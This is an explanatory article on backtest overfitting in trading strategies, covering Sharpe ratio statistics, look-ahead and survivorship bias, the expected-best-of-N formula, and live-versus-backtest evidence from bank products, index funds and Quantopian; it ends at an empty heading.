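# Backtest overfitting in finance and what it implies for testing AI-proposed strategies on historical data

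## What does a backtest measure?

A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past data. An investor writes down a rule for buying and selling, runs it through years of recorded prices one day at a time, and adds up the profits and losses. Hedge funds, academic economists and hobbyists all do this, because the alternative is to trade the rule with real money and wait. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) observe in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that investors then tend to give their capital to whichever strategy has the best simulated record. Strategies chosen this way usually do worse afterwards than they did in the simulation.

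### One rule, step by step

A popular rule called "crossing moving averages" compares a share's average price over the last few days with its average over a longer stretch. The investor owns the share while the short average is above the long one and holds cash otherwise, in the hope that a rising price will keep rising. Real versions often use windows of 50 and 200 days, but windows of two and four days involve the same arithmetic. Suppose a share closes at 100, 98 and 97 on its first three days and then continues like this:

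| Day | Closing price | Two-day average | Four-day average | Signal at the close | Position during the day | Share's return | Strategy's return before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99 | 98.00 | 98.50 | out | out | – | – |
| 5 | 102 | 100.50 | 99.00 | in | out | +3.03% | 0 |
| 6 | 103 | 102.50 | 100.25 | in | in | +0.98% | +0.98% |
| 7 | 101 | 102.00 | 101.25 | in | in | −1.94% | −1.94% |
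| 8 | 98 | 99.50 | 101.00 | out | in | −2.97% | −2.97% |

At the close of day 5, the short average moves above the long one, and the signal changes to "in". The simulated investor buys at about that closing price, 102, so she misses the 3% jump that triggered the signal and earns her first return on day 6. On day 8, the averages cross back and she sells at 98, a loss of 3.9%.

A backtest then subtracts trading costs. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of trading large US shares through a retail broker in 2024 at 18 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of each trade. This consists of 15 basis points of commission and 3 of slippage, the gap between the price an investor expects and the price she gets. Buying and selling once at that rate increases the 3.9% loss to 4.3%.

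A real backtest repeats these steps over thousands of days, usually for many shares at once, and summarizes the daily returns in a few yearly figures. Of these, investors quote the Sharpe ratio most often.

### The Sharpe ratio and its t-statistic

The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate (the interest on a short-term government note, say) divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. It expresses return per unit of variability. For a strategy with *q* returns a year, the annual figure is

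Sharpe ratio = (average excess return ÷ standard deviation) × √*q*.

The square root is there because, over a year of *q* independent returns, the average return is multiplied by *q* but the standard deviation only by √*q*. Suppose the moving-average rule, with sensible windows, earns an average of 0.04% a day above the risk-free rate after costs, with a daily standard deviation of 1%. With about 252 trading days in a year, its annual Sharpe ratio is 0.04 × √252, or about 0.63. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, warned against routinely multiplying monthly ratios by √12, because returns may not be independent. If good months tend to follow good months, annual returns vary more than the formula implies, and the annual ratio comes out too high.

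Lo's broader point was that any Sharpe ratio is an estimate from a limited sample. For a ratio of ordinary size based on daily or monthly returns, the standard error is close to 1 ÷ √*y*, where *y* is the number of years of data. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, so

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √(number of years).

With five years of data, the rule above has a t-statistic of 0.63 × √5, or about 1.4. Researchers conventionally require about 2, which a strategy with no merit would exceed by luck roughly one time in forty. The rule would need ten years of equally good results to reach that level. With only five, its true Sharpe ratio could plausibly lie anywhere from slightly below zero to about 1.5.

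For comparison, the slides *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* give the US stock market a Sharpe ratio of 0.64, almost the same, but with a standard error of 0.10 and a t-statistic of 6.2. The market's estimate is more precise because it uses more than ninety years of returns.

A t-statistic above 2 does not mean that a strategy has a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how many good strategies there were to find. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd) lists this misreading among five common errors, along with treating returns as normally distributed. A strategy that earns a little almost every month but loses a lot once a decade can show an excellent Sharpe ratio for nine years.

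### In-sample, out-of-sample and live

How much a record is worth also depends on whether the data were used to design or choose the strategy. Data used this way are called in-sample, and all other data are out-of-sample. If a researcher tries several pairs of windows on prices from 2010 to 2019 and keeps the best pair, its results for those years are in-sample. Prices from 2020 to 2024 would be out-of-sample, provided the researcher did not look at them and then adjust the windows. This is hard for an outsider to check, since the researcher usually had the whole price history from the start.

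Live performance begins when the strategy starts trading with real money, or when its author fixes the rules and new data arrive. Bailey and colleagues single out Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later, using prices from after the announcement.

Investors give live records more weight than backtests, so a firm can profit by presenting a backtest as a live record. F-Squared Investments sold a strategy called AlphaSector that moved money in and out of nine exchange-traded funds, each tracking one sector of the US stock market. From 2008 to 2013 the firm advertised a record going back to April 2001 as the results of real client accounts and "not backtested". But it had created the strategy in 2008 and calculated the results for earlier years afterwards. In December 2014 the US Securities and Exchange Commission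 (SEC, 2014) announced that F-Squared had admitted wrongdoing and would pay $35 million.

### How a backtest can mislead

F-Squared's record also had look-ahead bias, which is the use of information that was not available at the simulated date. An honest backtest can have this fault too. In the table above, an error of one row is enough to cause it. If the simulation applies each day's signal to that same day's return, the investor owns the share on days 5, 6 and 7 and makes 2%, whereas the correct simulation loses 3.9%.

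F-Squared's analyst made the same mistake with weekly data. Most of the AlphaSector record used signals from 41-week and 61-week moving averages, and the analyst applied each signal a week too early, so the model portfolio bought just before rises and sold just before falls. The SEC's *In the Matter of F-Squared Investments, Inc* (2014) compares results for $100,000 invested from April 2001 to August 2008. The investment would have grown to $128,000 in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and to $138,000 in the strategy with correctly timed signals, but F-Squared advertised $235,000. The analyst noticed the error within weeks and told the chief executive, but the firm kept using the number for five years. By June 2014, about $28.5 billion was invested according to AlphaSector indexes.

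Academic backtests can also contain look-ahead bias. Glabadanidis (2015), in *Market timing with moving averages*, reported risk-adjusted returns of 3–7% a year after costs from a moving-average rule, across US portfolios, seven international markets and 18,000 individual shares. Zakamulin (2018), in *Revisiting the Profitability of Market Timing with Moving Averages*, reran the simulations and traced the unusually high returns to look-ahead bias. Testing the rule on so many markets and shares did not expose the problem because every test contained the same timing error.

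Survivorship bias comes from leaving out companies that failed or otherwise dropped from view. It usually enters a backtest through the list of shares. For example, someone testing a strategy for small Indian companies might download today's membership of the small-company index and test the strategy on those companies back to 2016. Ranse (2026), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, measured the effect for an index of about 250 such companies. From 2016 to 2025, an equal-weighted portfolio of the current members returned 26.17% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 1.160, while a portfolio of all 1,437 companies that had ever belonged to the index returned 21.23% with a ratio of 1.063.

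Only 16.1% of the 1,437 companies had left the stock exchange; about a third had grown too large for the index and another third had shrunk out of it. The size of the gap is approximate because the exchange does not publish past membership lists. Ranse reconstructed them by ranking companies on the value of their shares traded each day, and estimates that the reconstruction is 85–90% accurate. Ranse also cites earlier studies of US mutual funds that put the overstatement at one to two percentage points a year.

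Trading costs reduce returns most for strategies that trade often. If the moving-average rule makes twenty trades a year at 18 basis points each, its costs come to 3.6% a year, and a backtest that leaves them out would show a Sharpe ratio of 0.86 instead of the true 0.63. Price impact is harder to include. A fund that tries to buy a tenth of a small company in one afternoon will drive up the price, but the historical record contains only the price without the fund's orders.

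A backtest's result can depend on the software, even when the strategy, data and cost rate are fixed. *Correctness of Backtest Engines* (2015) warned that some tests have no single correct result. For example, daily high and low prices may show that a share touched both the investor's profit target and her stop-loss, but not which it touched first. The paper also warned that trading platforms sometimes get even the clear cases wrong. Yin and colleagues have since measured the effect of software by running 15 strategies through five backtesting engines. They used 180 S&P 500 companies in 30 groups of six, over 2020–2024, with costs from zero to 60 basis points a trade.

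The five engines agreed exactly when trading costs were zero. With costs included, the largest gap between any two engines stayed below 0.5% of total return for 12 of the 15 strategies. The widest gap, 3.71%, came from a strategy that replaced its whole portfolio every month at 36 basis points a trade. The paper converts this into about $37 million a year on a $1 billion portfolio, which looks too high because the 3.71% is a relative difference in total return over five years. The choice of engine never turned a positive Sharpe ratio negative, but few strategies had ratios close enough to zero to make this a hard test.

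Yin and colleagues report more worrying numbers on what they had to repair or discard before starting the comparison. They count seven defects in three packages, one of them partly caused by their own connecting code. Backtrader, a widely used library, divides the user's commission rate by 100 by default, so a researcher who enters 18 basis points pays 0.18. It also rejected purchases when the sales meant to fund them came later in the queue. Before the repairs, its result on the zero-cost strategy was off by 97%. Another package, NautilusTrader, stopped after 62 of 1,258 trading days without an error message. A researcher using only one engine would have had little reason to suspect these defects, because the faulty Backtrader runs still produced a believable profit curve.

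A backtest can mislead even without these faults. Selection bias arises when someone reports the best of many noisy results as if it were the only one. If someone tests ten worthless rules on a year of data, the best will show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.57 on average, by Bailey and colleagues' calculation. The market can also change. A rule tuned on decades of falling interest rates may be useless in a year like 2022, when central banks raised rates quickly.

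### Why finance is a favourable case

Even so, a trading strategy is easier to test on historical data than most other things people would like to test that way, because a small investor's trades do not noticeably move prices. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Financial Portfolio Management Problem* (2017), which trains a program to divide money among assets, explicitly assumes that the program's actions do not influence future prices. Under that assumption, one can calculate the result of any action from the price record, including actions nobody took. For example, the prices in the table above can be used to score the moving-average rule. They also show that holding the share from day 4 to day 8 would have lost 1%, and that doing the exact opposite of the rule would have gained 3%.

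Hospital records, by contrast, show how a patient fared on the drug she received but not how she would have fared on another, so judging a new treatment policy from them takes extra assumptions. Statisticians call this problem off-policy evaluation.

The advantage shrinks as trades get larger or interact more with other people's trades. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) points out that historical market data does not show the prices that would have followed a different large order. It also notes that a learning program can learn to exploit the simulator's simplifications, for instance by trading at a price that was never available in real time.

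Market makers, who continuously offer both to buy and to sell, are an extreme case because other traders react to their offers. When a program posts an offer in a replay of past data, the recorded events that follow do not change in response. Ragel and Challet (2024), in *Consistent time travel for realistic interactions with historical data*, propose jumping instead to another moment in the record when the market was in a matching state and the same action took place, then continuing from there. Their program earned significantly more with this method than with a plain replay, so ignoring the market's reaction does not always overstate a strategy's profits.

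Ordinary investors trading modest sums in large companies are well within the conditions that favour backtesting. Running one more test takes almost no effort for them, which helps honest researchers but equally helps anyone, or any program, searching millions of rules for one that looks good. AI systems can now propose and test trading strategies far faster than markets produce new data to check them. How much should a good historical record count when an AI has proposed the strategy, and does the answer apply to fields with less complete records than a list of prices?

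## How does searching produce good results from worthless strategies?

If a researcher backtests a hundred worthless strategies and keeps the best, its record will probably look impressive. This is backtest overfitting, which means choosing a strategy because it fits features of the historical sample that will not recur. Bailey and colleagues calculated how good the best strategy should look on average. In the simplest case, this depends on how many strategies the researcher tried and how many years of data she used.

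### The expected best of *N* trials

If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, its measured ratio will vary around zero by chance, following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the standard error given earlier, 1 ÷ √*y* for *y* years of data. This error depends only on the number of years, so daily prices give no more precise an estimate than monthly ones.

Now suppose the researcher tries *N* such strategies, all independent, and keeps the one with the highest measured ratio. The calculation is easiest in standard errors, with a conversion to Sharpe ratios at the end.

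Each of *N* worthless strategies has a 1-in-*N* chance of exceeding a certain level by luck. For ten strategies, that level is 1.28 standard errors, so on average one of the ten will exceed it. The general formula for the level is Z⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*), where Z⁻¹ gives the point on the bell curve with a given share of the curve below it.

The best of the ten usually lands above 1.28, since all ten fall short only 35% of the time. To find out how far above, Bailey and colleagues use a theorem about maxima. As *N* grows, the distribution of the best result approaches a fixed shape, the Gumbel distribution, which has a long tail on the high side. Its width is the gap between the level above and a higher one, Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(*eN*)), where *e* is about 2.718. For ten strategies the higher level is 1.79, which a single strategy has a 1-in-27 chance of exceeding. The average of a Gumbel distribution lies 0.577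 widths above its starting level, and this number is Euler's constant, γ. The expected best of ten is therefore 1.28 + 0.577 × (1.79 − 1.28), or 1.57. Written for any *N*, the formula is

expected best ≈ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(*eN*)).

With one year of data, the standard error is 1, which gives the Sharpe ratio of 1.57 mentioned earlier. The formula is an approximation for large *N* and gives slightly high values when *N* is small. The exact value for *N* = 10 is 1.54.

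The expected best result also has a simple upper bound, √(2 ln *N*). For any positive number *t*, the quantity *e*^(*t* × best) cannot exceed the sum of *e*^(*t* × result) over all *N* results, and that sum averages *N* × *e*^(*t*²/2). The expected best is therefore at most (ln *N*)/*t* + *t*/2, which is smallest when *t* = √(2 ln *N*). *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) notes that the bound holds even if the results are not independent. Researchers still use it as a quick limit on the best result to expect from luck, and *MadEvolve* (Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a search of 335 steps by language models. The bound is loose for small searches, giving 2.15 for ten trials instead of 1.57, and is still about 6% too high for a billion.

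### More trials or more years

To convert standard errors into annual Sharpe ratios, divide by √*y*:

| Independent trials, all worthless | Expected best, in standard errors | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 5 years of data | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 1 million | 4.87 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
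| 1 billion | 6.09 | 2.72 | 1.36 |

The best result expected from luck alone rises fastest over the first few trials and more slowly after that. Going from a thousand trials to a million adds 1.61 standard errors, and going from a million to a billion adds only 1.22. The moving-average rule in the previous section had a Sharpe ratio of 0.63 over five years, which is about what the best of seven or eight worthless rules would show. The best of 25 would, on average, reach a t-statistic of 2, the conventional threshold.

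For a given number of worthless strategies, the best annualized Sharpe ratio expected from luck shrinks with the square root of the length of the history, so four times as much data halves it. Extra trials have a much weaker effect. A researcher with 20 years of data would have to try 2.7 million worthless strategies before her expected best reached 1.13, which someone with five years of data can expect from a hundred. But she can run the extra trials in an afternoon, while getting more data means waiting or using data from decades when markets worked differently.

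### The minimum backtest length

The same formula can be turned around to ask how many years of data a search needs. If *E* is the expected best in standard errors and *S* is a Sharpe ratio that would impress an investor, then setting *E* ÷ √*y* equal to *S* and solving for *y* gives

minimum backtest length = (*E* ÷ *S*)² years.

For 45 trials, *E* is 2.24, so five years of data are just enough to keep the expected best Sharpe ratio down to 1. With two years of data, the limit is seven trials. A hundred trials require 6.4 years, a million require almost 24, and a billion require 37. Halving *S* to 0.5 quadruples the years required. The upper bound gives a simpler formula, 2 ln *N* ÷ *S*², but it overstates the data needed, giving 7.6 years for 45 trials instead of five.

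Researchers can use up these allowances quickly. Bailey and colleagues give the example of a strategy with seven on/off settings, such as whether to trade on Mondays, which make 128 combinations. If the combinations behave independently, the best of them has an expected Sharpe ratio above 2.6 on one year of data.

The "minimum backtest length" gives less protection than its name suggests, and Bailey and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. At exactly that length, the best of the worthless strategies has a Sharpe ratio of *S* on average, so it often exceeds *S*. With 45 trials on five years of data, the best worthless strategy exceeds 1 about 44% of the time. Byrnes (2015), in *Extreme Value Theory and Backtest Overfitting in Finance*, therefore treats the expected best Sharpe ratio as a minimum test and proposes a stricter hurdle that the best worthless strategy would rarely clear.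 With 45 trials, limiting the chance of being fooled to 5% requires either raising the hurdle from 1 to 1.36 on five years of data or keeping it at 1 and using 9.3 years of data.

### When trials overlap or some strategies are good

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that every strategy is worthless. Real searches usually violate both assumptions. A rule with windows of 50 and 200 days holds nearly the same positions as one with windows of 51 and 200, so trying the second adds little to the chance of a lucky result. Real searches may also include a few strategies with some merit, which are more likely than the worthless ones to produce the best result.

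*Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (Pav, 2026) tested ways to correct a winner's Sharpe ratio on simulated searches of 10 to 2,500 strategies with half a year to eight years of data. One way is to subtract the expected best from the winner's ratio. When the strategies' true ratios followed a bell curve, this removed too much, because part of the winner's lead was real. The James–Stein estimator worked better in most of the simulations. It moves the winner's ratio towards the average of all the trials, and moves it further when the trials differ by no more than noise would explain. Over 60,000 simulated searches, the James–Stein estimate had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the winner's true ratio, compared with 0.62 for subtracting the expected best and 0.21 for the uncorrected ratio.

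Those simulations used strategies with independent returns. In a second set, Pav used correlated returns, and the corrections lost much of their advantage. If all the strategies are lucky and unlucky at the same times, luck barely affects which one performs best, so selection bias disappears as the correlation approaches 1. At correlations between 0.75 and 0.9, the uncorrected ratio tracked the true value slightly better than either correction.

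The expected-best formula is thus a benchmark for how much luck a search could produce, but a poor estimate of how much luck went into a particular winner. It is still useful for deciding whether a record is surprising, and the deflated Sharpe ratio, a later statistic, uses it for this purpose.

### Searching random prices

Bailey and colleagues also demonstrated the effect using prices that no strategy could predict. They generated 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, as a random walk, in which each day's change is independent of everything before it. Then they searched for the best monthly trading rule. They varied the entry day (any of 22 business days), the holding period (up to 20 days), the size of loss that would trigger an early exit, and whether the rule bet on a rise or a fall, which gave 8,800 combinations.

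The best-performing rule bought on the 11th business day of each month, held for four days, and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A significance test that ignored the other 8,799 combinations gave a less than 1% chance that the true ratio was below zero. An investor who saw only this rule might well have believed in a mid-month effect and could probably have thought of a reason for it, such as when salaries are paid.

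If all 8,800 combinations had been independent, the formula would have predicted a best ratio of about 1.9. The actual best was 1.27, which matches the prediction for roughly a hundred independent trials. This is only one run, but a lower ratio makes sense because some combinations are nearly identical, such as holding for four days and holding for five.

In 2014 Bailey, Ger and colleagues put a similar search on a public website, described in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*. The program generates random prices, finds the best monthly rule for them, and applies that rule to a second stretch of random prices. In the paper's example, the Sharpe ratio drops from 1.59 to −0.18. Byrnes ran the tool with different settings, and the ratio fell from 1.91 to −0.21.

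Single runs like these are weak evidence of the average result, so the developers also ran the program 400 times. In half of the runs, it searched 55,000 combinations on ten years of daily prices. Across all 400, the winning combinations' Sharpe ratios clustered around 0.9 in-sample and around zero out-of-sample.

A later version of the tool also accepts real prices. In *Online tools for demonstration of backtest overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2015) show a search on the S&P 500 index. The best strategy it found had a ratio of 0.85 in-sample and a much lower but still positive ratio afterwards. This is harder to interpret than the random-walk results because the index rose a great deal between 1962 and 2014, the period the tool covers. A rule that merely owned the index for part of each month could make money without any skill in timing.

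The same group built a second program, the Tenure Maker, which imitates academic forecasting instead of calendar rules. It generates 1,250 random daily returns and builds an equation to predict each one from earlier ones, using running totals, powers, lagged values and products of these. At each step it adds the term that raises the Sharpe ratio most. The resulting ratios tend to be even higher than those of the calendar rules, because equations can fit the data in more independent ways.

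The program is named after the lecturers who get tenure by publishing such results. It proves that a researcher could get a publishable result from pure noise. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) infers from it that most strategies in rigorous journals are probably overfit, but the program cannot show how often researchers have published overfit strategies. That requires checking the published strategies on new data.

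### Do overfit strategies lose money or just earn nothing?

When prices follow a random walk, the strategy with the best backtest earns zero on average afterwards. Bailey and colleagues go further in the abstract of their 2014 paper, claiming that under what they call "memory effects", an overfit strategy has negative expected returns out of sample. If so, a good backtest would be a reason to expect losses, and an investor would do better to choose a strategy at random.

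The first simulation used random walks with no memory and no trend. It selected the path with the best Sharpe ratio in the first half and followed it through the second. The selected paths had ratios from 1.2 to 2.6 in the first half and from about −1.5 to 1.5 in the second, centred on zero. With a positive trend, performance in the second half would also have been positive, though worse than in the first. In this case, selecting the best path raised the investor's expectations too high but did not make later performance worse.

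They then shifted each path so that its average return over the two halves together was exactly zero. The best performers in the first half now lost money in the second, and the better they had done, the more they lost. The shift guarantees this, because if the two halves are equally long and the overall average is zero, a strategy that earned an average of 0.05% a day in the first half must lose an average of 0.05% a day in the second. Similarly, if more than half of the first 26 cards in a pack are red, most of the rest must be black.

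In real markets, nothing forces a strategy's total profit over a past and a future period to equal a number set in advance. The simulation could impose this constraint only because it had already generated both halves of the data. Even if the constraint held, the theorem Bailey and colleagues prove from it would only rank strategies. Of two strategies with the same overall average return and equal volatility, the one that did better in-sample would do worse out of sample, but it could still make money. If the shared average is 0.04% a day, a strategy that earned 0.06% a day in the first half still earns 0.02% a day in the second.

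The paper's other version of memory is more realistic. It assumes that a strategy's *cumulative* profit keeps returning to a long-run level. Each day the profit keeps a fraction φ of its distance from that level, and then a random shock moves it. With φ = 0.995, half of any deviation disappears in about 138 days on average. Suppose the long-run level is zero and the winner of a search has made 10% by the end of the in-sample period. An investor who buys in at that point should expect to lose about five percentage points over the next 138 days and about 2.5 more over the 138 days after that.

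Here the winner does have negative expected returns, but the expected losses shrink as the profit nears its long-run level, and they never total more than the ten points the strategy was ahead. The phrase "persistent losses", used in the 2014 paper on the web tool, is too strong for this model.

Bailey and colleagues defend the assumption that real strategies behave this way by noting that most hedge fund strategies have serially correlated performance. But serial correlation can work in either direction. If good months tend to follow good months, a strategy chosen for its recent success should do slightly better than average for a while. The argument holds only if gains tend to reverse. The paper lists several plausible causes of reversals, including overcrowded trades, bursting bubbles and economic cycles, but does not measure how common or how large such reversals are. Its theorems show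 that overfitting would be costly in a market where reversals dominate, but not whether actual markets are like that.

Trading costs can make an overfit strategy lose money even if there is no memory in the data. With the same costs and volatility as in the moving-average example, a rule whose return averages zero before costs has a Sharpe ratio of about −0.23 after costs.

Bailey and colleagues suspect that most strategies with market-beating backtests combine some real insight with some overfitting, and that investors who believe the inflated results will often borrow to invest more. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.3 might be worth a modest investment, but an investor who thinks the ratio is 1.5 may borrow so much that an ordinary bad year ruins them.

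## How much do selected strategies lose when they trade live?

The expected-best formula estimates how good a result a search could produce by luck. Researchers measure how much performance real strategies lose by comparing results before and after a fixed date, usually the day a bank or fund company launched the strategy.

### Strategies sold by investment banks

Investment banks sell pension funds and other large investors "alternative beta" products, which follow fixed trading rules such as borrowing in currencies with low interest rates and lending in currencies with high ones. These products suit a comparison of performance before and after launch because the bank typically cannot change the rules once a product has launched, as the asset manager Alpha Architect explained in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016).

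Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017) studied 215 of these strategies, covering shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and mixtures of them. The average strategy had 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 years of live results, ending in early 2015. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. The median strategy lost 73% of its ratio.

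Only 18 of the 215 strategies did at least as well live as in their backtests. If the backtests had been unbiased, about half should have. Sixty-five had a negative live Sharpe ratio, but bad luck could explain most of these. Over 4.6 years, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.47, so if every strategy had a true ratio of 0.31, about a quarter of them, or 54 of the 215, would still lose money by chance.

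Many of the live periods included the financial crisis of 2008–2009. When Suhonen and his co-authors used only the three years before and after each launch, the median fall was 62%. This check cannot have avoided the crisis for most of the older strategies, although Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) describes it as doing so. Ninety-six of these strategies went live between 2005 and 2009, so their first three years of live trading would usually have included part of the crisis.

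The strategies with the most rules, filters and parameters lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest ones. Overfitting would produce this pattern, since every extra parameter gives the designer more variants to try. But complexity is only a rough guide to how many variants a bank tried, and complex strategies may also fail more easily when markets change.

Selection alone could explain the whole fall in the Sharpe ratio from 1.20 to 0.31, although this calculation does not show that it did. With 10.7 years of data, the standard error is about 0.31, so the fall of 0.89 equals 2.9 standard errors. By the expected-best formula, the best of about 300 independent, equally good variants would exceed its true ratio by that much on average. A search of that size is easy, since a strategy with nine on/off settings has 512 variants.

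A follow-up by Suhonen and Lennkh, which LeCompte summarizes in *Alternative Beta Live*, suggests that these products made some money as a group. The 349 live strategies it covered earned 0.80% a year before costs from 2008 to 2017, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.88. These figures imply a volatility of only 0.9% a year, so they almost certainly describe a portfolio in which the strategies' gains and losses partly cancelled out. The ratio is therefore not comparable with the 0.31 for a typical single strategy. Strategies that traded shares did worse, with a ratio of 0.21.

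A larger and more recent cohort shows a similar proportional fall. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, followed 1,726 strategies from ten banks and asset managers between 2009 and 2025. Liu rescaled each strategy's returns to a volatility of 10% a year, so a 10% return corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 1. Among the 1,694 strategies with a full year of live data, the average return fell from 4.1% in the year before launch to 1.0% in the year after. Returns on commodity strategies fell from 6.5% to 2.1%. Returns on interest-rate strategies fell from 1.9% to 1.1%, a difference small enough to be noise.

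Liu's data exclude strategies that the banks designed but never launched. Including them would probably make the average fall smaller, not larger as Liu argues, because banks presumably reject strategies with poor backtests, and a poor backtest owes less to good luck that would disappear in live trading.

### Indexes built for funds

An exchange-traded fund's index can have a long history before anyone invests in it, because the index provider can apply today's rules to old prices. The fund company Vanguard examined 370 indexes from 2000 to 2011, each with at least six months of data before and after its launch. ThinkAdvisor's *ETF Buyers, Beware of Back-Filled Indexes* (2012) reports that 87% of them beat the US stock market in the backtest and 51% beat it after launch. On average, they beat the market by 10.31% a year in the five years before launch and trailed it by 0.93% a year in the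 five years after.

Comparing every index with the whole US market is crude. An index of energy companies, for example, may beat the market for years because oil is expensive, and a provider may launch it for that reason. *The Smart Beta Mirage* (Huang, Song and Xiang, 2024) makes a more careful comparison using 238 US share funds listed between 2000 and 2018. These "smart beta" funds choose or weight companies by something other than market value, such as how cheap their shares are. The paper measures each index's alpha, which is the return left after subtracting what its exposure to the overall market would explain.

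The indexes' average alpha was 2.77% a year in the backtests, which covered about 13 years, and −0.44% a year in the six or so years after listing. One was an "enhanced" version of a value index that had failed to beat the market since 1997. The provider designed the new version in 2014. It beat the market by a wide margin in the backtest but trailed the market after a fund began tracking it.

The size of the fall depends on the period measured. Average alpha fell from 1.21% in the year before listing to 0.69% in the year after, a difference that could be due to chance. Over three years on each side, it fell from 1.51% to 0.15%. This may be partly because some indexes were public before a fund adopted them. On average, the index came out three years before the fund's listing, so some of the "before" results were live. When Huang and colleagues divided the results at the index's release date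 instead, the fall was larger.

Fund companies have a reason to want good backtests. During their first year, funds whose indexes had a backtested alpha one standard deviation higher took in extra money equal to about 6% of their assets each month. The median fund took in 11% a month.

### The Quantopian algorithms

Quantopian was a website where tens of thousands of people wrote and backtested trading algorithms. The tests ran on its computers, so the company could see how much testing each person had done, which banks and fund companies do not normally reveal. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), a paper by four Quantopian employees, studied 888 algorithms with at least six months of data from after the backtest period.

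The backtests started in 2010 and ended when the algorithms were deployed in the first half of 2015. The later period ran from June 2015 to February 2016, and the researchers simulated both periods with estimated trading costs. Backtest Sharpe ratios explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. Algorithms with higher annual returns in the backtest tended to have slightly lower annual returns afterwards.

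The gap between backtest and later Sharpe ratios was larger for algorithms whose developers had done more backtesting. The researchers measured backtesting by the total number of days simulated, so one ten-year test counted as much as ten one-year tests. Developers who tested more may also have differed in other ways, but this is the only one of these studies with direct data on the search for strategies.

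In a forum discussion of the Wiecki paper, the winner of Quantopian's first contest said he had chosen his shares by searching the web for lists such as "best performing stocks of 2013", because the contest required a good backtest over that period. He also adjusted one parameter to reduce the largest loss in the backtest. The algorithm did very well during the one-month contest and then performed badly. Its backtest was overfitted, and it also had look-ahead bias, because nobody in early 2013 could have known which shares would do best that year.

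### What can six months of returns show?

Six months of returns are so noisy that a low figure would be likely even if nobody had overfitted, so the 2.5% figure is not strong evidence that backtests are useless.

Suppose the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a variance of 0.25. Each backtest covers five years, so luck adds a variance of 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2, and the measured backtest ratios have a total variance of 0.45. Luck over the next six months adds 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, for a total of 2.25. If luck in the two periods is independent, only the true ratios connect them, so the covariance is 0.25. The share of variation explained is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

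0.25² ÷ (0.45 × 2.25) = 6.2%.

So a perfectly honest set of backtests would explain only about 6% of what happened next. The share rises with a longer follow-up or a wider spread of true ratios:

| Follow-up after a five-year backtest | True ratios spread by 0.25 | True ratios spread by 0.5 | True ratios spread by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.7% | 6% | 28% |
| 1 year | 1.4% | 11% | 42% |
| 5 years | 6% | 31% | 69% |
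| Unlimited | 24% | 56% | 83% |

Nobody knows the true spread among Quantopian's algorithms. If it were 0.37, backtests with no overfitting would explain 2.5% of the variation in live performance, about the most that Wiecki and colleagues found. Their result is therefore compatible with a lot of overfitting or with none. All 888 algorithms also traded during the same few months, so many of them had the same good or bad luck, and the sample is less informative than its size suggests.

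Risk was much easier to predict. LeCompte reports in *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies* that an algorithm's volatility in the backtest explained 67% of the variation in its later volatility. Six months of daily returns are enough to measure volatility to within about 6%, but they give only a very rough estimate of the average return. This also suggests that noise is a large part of why the Sharpe ratios matched so poorly.

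Wiecki and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model to predict later Sharpe ratios from many features of each backtest. It explained 17% of the variation in those ratios among algorithms left out of its training. If the true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, knowing them exactly would explain only 0.25 ÷ 2.25, or 11%, of the variation in later ratios.

There are two likely explanations. The true spread may have been wider, at least 0.64. Honest backtest ratios should then have explained about 11% instead of less than 2.5%, and overfitting becomes a good explanation for the difference. Or the model may have learned which types of algorithm happened to do well in those months. Testing on the held-out algorithms could not rule this out, because they traded in the same months as the others. The researchers acknowledge this second possibility in a passage reproduced in Quantpedia's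 *Quantopian’s Academic Paper About In vs. Out-of-Sample Performance of Trading Algorithms*.

The same problem affects one of Liu's results. Among the bank strategies, each extra percentage point of return in the year before launch was associated with only 0.14 points more in the year after. With one year of returns before launch and one after, and a spread of 0.5, backtests without overfitting would give about 0.20.

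Noise affects the other kinds of evidence much less. Bad luck after launch is as likely as good luck, so the two largely cancel out in an average over many strategies, unless the strategies all depend on the same market conditions. Bad luck therefore cannot easily explain why the median Sharpe ratio of 215 bank strategies fell from 1.20 to 0.31. Nor can it easily explain why Quantopian's most heavily tested algorithms had the largest shortfalls, since luck in the later months did not depend on how much testing someone had done earlier.

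### Selection, costs, market change or crowding?

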